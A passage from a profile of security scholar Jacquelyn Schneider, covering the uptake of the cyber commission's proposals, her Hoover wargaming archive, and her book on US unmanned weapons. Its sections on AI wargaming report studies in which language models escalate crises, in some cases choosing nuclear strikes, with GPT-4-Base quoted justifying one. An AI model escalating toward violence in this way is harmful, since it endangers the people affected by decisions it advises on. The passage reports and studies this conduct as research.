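A pledge of this kind would add reassurance, which her five lines of effort lack. Deterrence usually needs reassurance as well as threats, because a rival that expects to be attacked anyway gains nothing by holding back. Her nuclear wargames also support the pledge, since only teams with a cyber exploit against the enemy's NC3 used nuclear weapons. But most teams that had the exploit used it in the severe crisis, so leaders might find the promise hard to keep. Rivals would also have trouble checking whether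 the United States was keeping it, because spying on a network can look much like preparing to attack it.

### Changing beliefs about cyber conflict

In 2023 Schneider and Erica Lonergan, who had led one of the commission's task forces, published an article on the role of beliefs in US cyber strategy, mainly beliefs about deterrence, norms and escalation. In a 2024 Hoover lecture, *From Offense to Defense*, Schneider argued that different assumptions about these subjects explain much of why strategy differs from one administration to the next.

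Officials under President Obama feared that cyber operations would lead to violence, so they tightly controlled American ones. They made deterrence a main pillar of strategy and hoped that internet users would develop norms by themselves. The first Trump administration largely gave up on deterrence, at least in the Defense Department. It loosened the controls and began to see cyber operations as a way to coerce other states without physical force. By the time of the Biden administration, deterrence applied only to the gravest attacks, and the main goal was resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover. Schneider had proposed roughly this split in a 2020 essay, but the lecture doesn't indicate that her essay caused the change.

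Schneider thought the war in Ukraine had done much to change officials' minds. Russia often used cyber operations after it had begun dropping bombs, and these operations did little to coerce Ukraine. She said there was no evidence in that war that cyber operations necessarily lead to violence. That is consistent with her wargames, but a war that began for other reasons is a poor test of whether a cyberattack could start one.

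She compared cyberattacks to termites eating away at a house's foundations and complained that strategists still pictured a bomb coming through the roof. She thought future strategies should pay more attention to trust, including whether people believe that their bank balances are real and that their votes go where they should.

The lecture is less reliable on Defend Forward. Schneider said the Defense Department had dropped it, but she spoke before the department released its 2023 strategy and had only its talking points. Lonergan, who helped write that strategy, said Defend Forward had remained integral to it in *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of expert reactions from RUSI, a British defence institute.

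### What became of the proposals

The commission was unusually successful at first. Congress put 22 of the commission's provisions into the defence act for fiscal 2021, including one that created a national cyber director in the White House. The State Department opened a cyber bureau in 2022. By 2024 the government had fully carried out 39 of the 82 recommendations.

*2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) put the figure a year later at 29, or 35%, the first large reversal since the yearly assessments began. The national cyber director now has a staff of 85 but cannot make other departments follow the office's decisions or move their cyber budgets. The head of the State Department bureau left in January 2025, and by October the administration had not nominated a successor. Congress has shown no interest in creating the cybersecurity committees that the commission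 wanted in each chamber. Even so, 35% is close to normal. FDD cites research by the political scientist Jordan Tama, who found that governments fully adopt about 31% of the proposals from national security commissions that do not follow a crisis.

The two recommendations closest to Schneider's research have fared better. Congress required the biennial exercise in the fiscal 2021 act, although both the Biden and Trump administrations later proposed cuts to a federal centre that supports such simulations. Congress also ordered reviews of cyber vulnerabilities in NC3 and had the Defense Department set up a working group to track them.

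King said at FDD's *America's Cyber Resiliency in 2025* (2025) event that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency for civilian cyber defence, had shrunk from about 3,300 employees to 2,200 that year. The cuts matter for Schneider's argument because a strategy of resilience needs people to help companies and local governments recover. King instead called for a declared deterrence strategy, since the country "can't patch our way out of this problem". He and Schneider both want better defences, but he expects threats of retaliation to prevent a much wider range of attacks than she does.

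The second Trump administration published its own cyber strategy in March 2026. In it, the administration promises both to shape attackers' behaviour by imposing consequences and to defeat them directly. Lonergan wrote in the RUSI collection that the strategy still leaves the relationship between deterrence and Defend Forward unresolved.

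## Hoover and Stanford: the wargaming initiative and research on AI

Schneider had moved to the Hoover Institution by March 2020. Hoover still called her a Hoover Fellow in February 2023, but by 2024 she had become the Hargrove Hoover Fellow, the title she holds now. She is also an affiliate of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). This seems to be a research tie and not a second job, since her CISAC profile gives her Hoover fellowship as her position. Three of her five co-authors on a 2024 paper about AI in wargames worked at CISAC.

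### The initiative and its archive

In February 2023, Schneider hosted a game about a crisis at sea, the first under a new wargaming centre at Hoover. She formally launched the centre as the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at a workshop in Washington on 23 May that year. By then she had run more than 100 games in five years, according to the Hoover Institution.

The initiative has three parts. The main one is a public online archive of games from scholars, governments, think tanks and industry, with the materials and data others need to check or rerun them. Much of the field keeps its games private, but Schneider said at the launch that "our focus is on being open source". The initiative also runs its own games for research and for training policymakers, and it uses events, publications and joint research to build a community of scholars who study wargaming as a method.

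While collecting old games, Schneider learned how much the quality of the records has declined. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, she explained that stenographers in the 1960s took down what players said word for word. Most later reports are polished summaries without the raw data, so readers cannot see how the writers reached their conclusions or what flaws the data had. She thinks the Pentagon simply stopped employing stenographers, though some of the candid remarks had also embarrassed the people who made them.

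The archive holds parts of the Sigma games on Vietnam, which ran from 1962 to 1967. In the two 1964 games, in which officials escalated step by step, generals, colonels and civilian officials met daily for two weeks and sent recommendations to a more senior group. That group included the director of the CIA, the national security adviser and General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff. A control team of regional and military experts decided the effects of each move, including how well bombing worked and how the American public reacted. The games indicated that a war would be long and expensive and that gradual escalation would fail. The officials who had played them still recommended the same policies, which Schneider calls a puzzle for scholars.

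The games' design may be part of the answer. The players chose to escalate, but the control team decided that escalation did not work, so a general who believed in bombing could blame the control team for a bad result. For the same reason, the games' accuracy is better evidence of the control team's judgement than of wargames' ability to predict.

### Who pays and who plays

Schneider drew a broader lesson in *What Wargames Really Reveal*, a December 2023 Foreign Affairs article subtitled "Outcomes Matter Less Than Who Pays and Who Plays" (full subtitle as given in Sea Control's *What Wargames Reveal with Dr. Jacquelyn Schneider*). Knowing who sponsored and played a game over Taiwan is therefore more informative than a headline about who won.

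In the 2024 interview, she explained that large organisations such as the Navy or Strategic Command pay for most games at the Naval War College and want something from them. The reports are written for the sponsors, she said, and probably leave out embarrassing moments. She still held this view in *Can War Games Predict Wars?* (Schneider and Kofman 2026), a November podcast episode in which she discussed why games so often confirm what their sponsors already believe. The episode also covers how political will tends to get lost in games, with examples from Vietnam to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

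Her own results give less support to the point about players, because undergraduates play her strategic games much as senior officials do, although nationality seems to matter. Her games also have sponsors. The Stanton Foundation paid for the maritime game, and the Bellevue Foundation supports her wargaming at Hoover. But she publishes her designs and data, so outsiders can check whether a sponsor's wishes shaped the result.

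### A misfiring weapon near Taiwan

By 2024 Schneider had spent two or three years running a game about AI-enabled weapons in a crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), on which she was the fifth of six authors, describes the game's design.

The game takes place in 2026. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts face a large number of small Chinese maritime militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Players act as National Security Council officials advising the president, who has given them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

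1. In the first move, teams recommend a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly tell each team that the weapon's accuracy is high or low, and that its crew is well or poorly trained.
2. In the second move, the president has used the weapon whatever the team advised. It has misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Teams plan what to do next, facing a China that wants either to escalate or to keep things as they are.

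The paper covers 214 players in 48 teams, with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government. About 300 people had played by the time of the 2024 interview. Schneider said in the interview that players generally did not trust the AI and hedged when they adopted it. They wanted some human oversight even if it made the weapon less effective, but nobody wanted people to work without any help from machines.

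China's behaviour made a significant difference to what the human teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. If players had been weighing the weapon's performance, teams with an accurate weapon should have given it more freedom. Their distrust may therefore have more to do with delegating to a machine at all than with how well it works, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect of accuracy or training.

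### Can a language model replace the players?

The same paper examined whether large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in text, would play this game as people do. Militaries have tried to replace human players before. John Emery, a political scientist who spoke at the initiative's launch, has studied Cold War games in which computer models replaced people. He found that play became more "rational" but also more nuclear. He told the audience that human players who had recommended bold action in their publications became extremely cautious when they had to decide themselves.

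Lamparth and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary players, whose ages, jobs and experience matched those of real participants, and then gave the team's decision. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment.

The models' overall pattern of choices was fairly similar to the experts'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as people did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. Despite this closer match, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon work fully automatically. It also fired more often when the researchers included the president's three priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

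The models were more aggressive than people in some respects and less so in others. In the first move, all three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the human teams did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined than people to use the AI weapon, but only to find targets. Longer simulated discussions made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts and took GPT-4o past them. Human teams that began with calming measures still turned aggressive in the second move about 65% of the time, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

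The simulated discussions were much less lifelike than the decisions. The imaginary players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the researchers told the models to make them argue. More seriously, changing who the players were made no significant difference to their choices, even when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. A sponsor therefore cannot use such a simulation to learn how a particular group of leaders would behave.

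### Eight nations and one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) studied how language models behave when put in charge of such decisions. Schneider was the last of six authors, and three others shared the lead role.

Eight invented nations dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. Each had a short history and goals based loosely on a real country, and the same model ran all eight. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model, always GPT-3.5, then summarised the consequences for everyone. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. The researchers ran each combination of model and opening ten times.

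They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 0, 4, 12 and 28 to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added up each nation's daily total. With a neutral opening, the averages were:

| Model | Escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | under 0.1% | 0% |
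| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, and nobody would normally deploy it. Its output once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The other four models, which are fairer tests, all escalated at the start and built up their armed forces, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, escalation sometimes rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in when this happened.

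The score can be misleading. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average but occasionally used nuclear weapons, and its score was low at least partly because it took far fewer actions than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The study had no human players, so when Rivera and colleagues wrote that people tend to be more cautious, they were comparing the models with players in Schneider's earlier games, which had different rules and scenarios. They presented the study as a proof of concept.

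### Newer models

Other researchers have since reused the experiment's design or studied the same question. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation is easy to remove, but also how much the model's behavior depends on a few words in its instructions. They did not measure whether the nations that escalated less still achieved their goals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the same design to legal and moral risks.

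*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew. Deadlines changed their behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 was passive and won no games without a deadline, but it won 75% of its games with one and became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack.

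*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 76 escalation scenarios. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts.

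These studies changed both the wargame and the models, so none of them is an exact replication. They support the finding of unpredictability better than the claim that models strongly tend toward nuclear war. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also provides clear counter-evidence. Models facing geopolitical scenarios could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. Developers have released stronger models since all of these studies.

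### Imitation without reasons

Schneider's explanation is that LLMs imitate how people talk about decisions without internalising how people make them. She gave it to The Record after she and Max Lamparth, a computer scientist and co-author of both papers, published *Why the Military Can't Trust AI* in Foreign Affairs in April 2024. She said a model may answer as a person would most of the time but sometimes use nuclear weapons early in a conflict. She praised the Pentagon's policies on testing AI but doubted that the people operating the weapons understood AI's limits as well as the people who wrote the policies did.

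The pacifists and sociopaths are the best evidence for her view, since a model that understood why a pacifist objects to force should have played one differently. But the experiment used older models and had one model speak for every player on a team. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce better discussions, and thought that training a separate model for each player might help.

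She was less sure why the models escalate. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a Politico article (Hirsh, 2025), presents her as puzzled by a disturbing pattern. She said that the AI was always playing Curtis LeMay, and that "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." Common Dreams connects the remark to the five models in the 2024 study, which were already old by then. Schneider and McSpadden returned to the question, including the role of open-ended stakes, in their September 2026 podcast episode.

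Rivera and colleagues had guessed that the escalation came from the training text, because scholars of international relations write far more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggested another cause. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the AI players set their own aims. The players found ways to resolve the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and both the objective and the nuclear weapons became factors in the crisis.

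League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and said they could not tell which explanation was right. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Rivera's and Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson proposed a few hundred runs with one model, varying only the goals and the way players choose moves. The experiment would also fill a gap in the work of Rivera and colleagues, who had admitted that they did not study nations without conflicting goals closely enough. Schneider's account of 1960s computer games fits the idea about goals rather well. She told The Record that those programs used nuclear weapons early because that was a way to win and they had no understanding of the human toll.

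There is also disagreement about whether AI belongs in a wargame at all. Cohen (2026) argued in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that a model cannot stand in for a person because it has no grudges, forgets differently and has more information than any official. League and Dawson replied to similar arguments that leaders will probably make decisions with AI advice, so researchers should study how the AI plays. Both positions can be right, because a model that is a poor substitute for a general may still advise one. Schneider's two papers address these problems separately.

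### *The Hand Behind Unmanned*

Schneider's work on AI weapons also includes historical research. In March 2025 she and Julia Macdonald, a political scientist at the University of Denver, launched *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a book about why the United States bought the unmanned weapons it has. They asked why an arsenal dominated by remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and Reaper was so poorly prepared for a war like the one in Ukraine, where both sides use masses of small drones, loitering munitions and ground-launched missiles.

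They traced decisions from early mines and torpedoes through missiles and satellites to modern drones, using documents and interviews with former Pentagon leaders such as Bill Perry and Bob Work. Schneider told an audience at the Hoover Institution that other accounts gave too much agency to the technology, and that their book was about people.

Their explanation relies mainly on two beliefs. One is that new technology periodically transforms war and gives an advantage to whoever adopts it first. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, spread this idea among younger officers and officials, and its adherents favoured long-range sensors and precision missiles. The other is that the American public will not tolerate casualties, a lesson many officers took from Vietnam, which led them to favour machines that kept troops out of danger. The attacks of September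 11 and the wars that followed made the second belief more influential. The Pentagon bought precise, expensive drones for hunting terrorists and put less into the missiles, mines and resilient communications it would need against China.

Each service also preferred machines that fit its identity. The Air Force adopted more unmanned aircraft than the others, but in ways that preserved its central mission of strategic air power. A belief that Americans are averse to casualties can also shape an arsenal, though Schneider, who learned about casualty aversion in her own military education, now thinks the evidence for it is mixed. She said Americans turn against losses when they do not believe in a war or expect to lose it.

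Reviewers admired the research but questioned how much the beliefs explain. Wes Hutto's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* called the book valuable but its causal story somewhat ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald credit individual champions with steering investment, yet in their account a champion succeeds only when a war makes the idea useful. Rhodes, in *Land Power Library*, wanted more on what commanders needed. The Predator, for example, was not especially advanced, but it could watch a target for longer than a crewed aircraft could. Rhodes also noted that the book misidentifies the aircraft Scott O'Grady was flying when he was shot down over Bosnia.

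The most damaging criticism came from Robert Coventry (2026), who pointed out in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence, that the book contains almost nothing about the CIA, which pioneered the use of the Predator. If service identity matters as much as Schneider and Macdonald claim, an agency outside the armed services was the obvious comparison. It might even have supported their argument, since the CIA had no corps of fighter pilots to protect. Coventry found their diagnosis of the arsenal's problems compelling, but noted that they do not say who should fix them or how.
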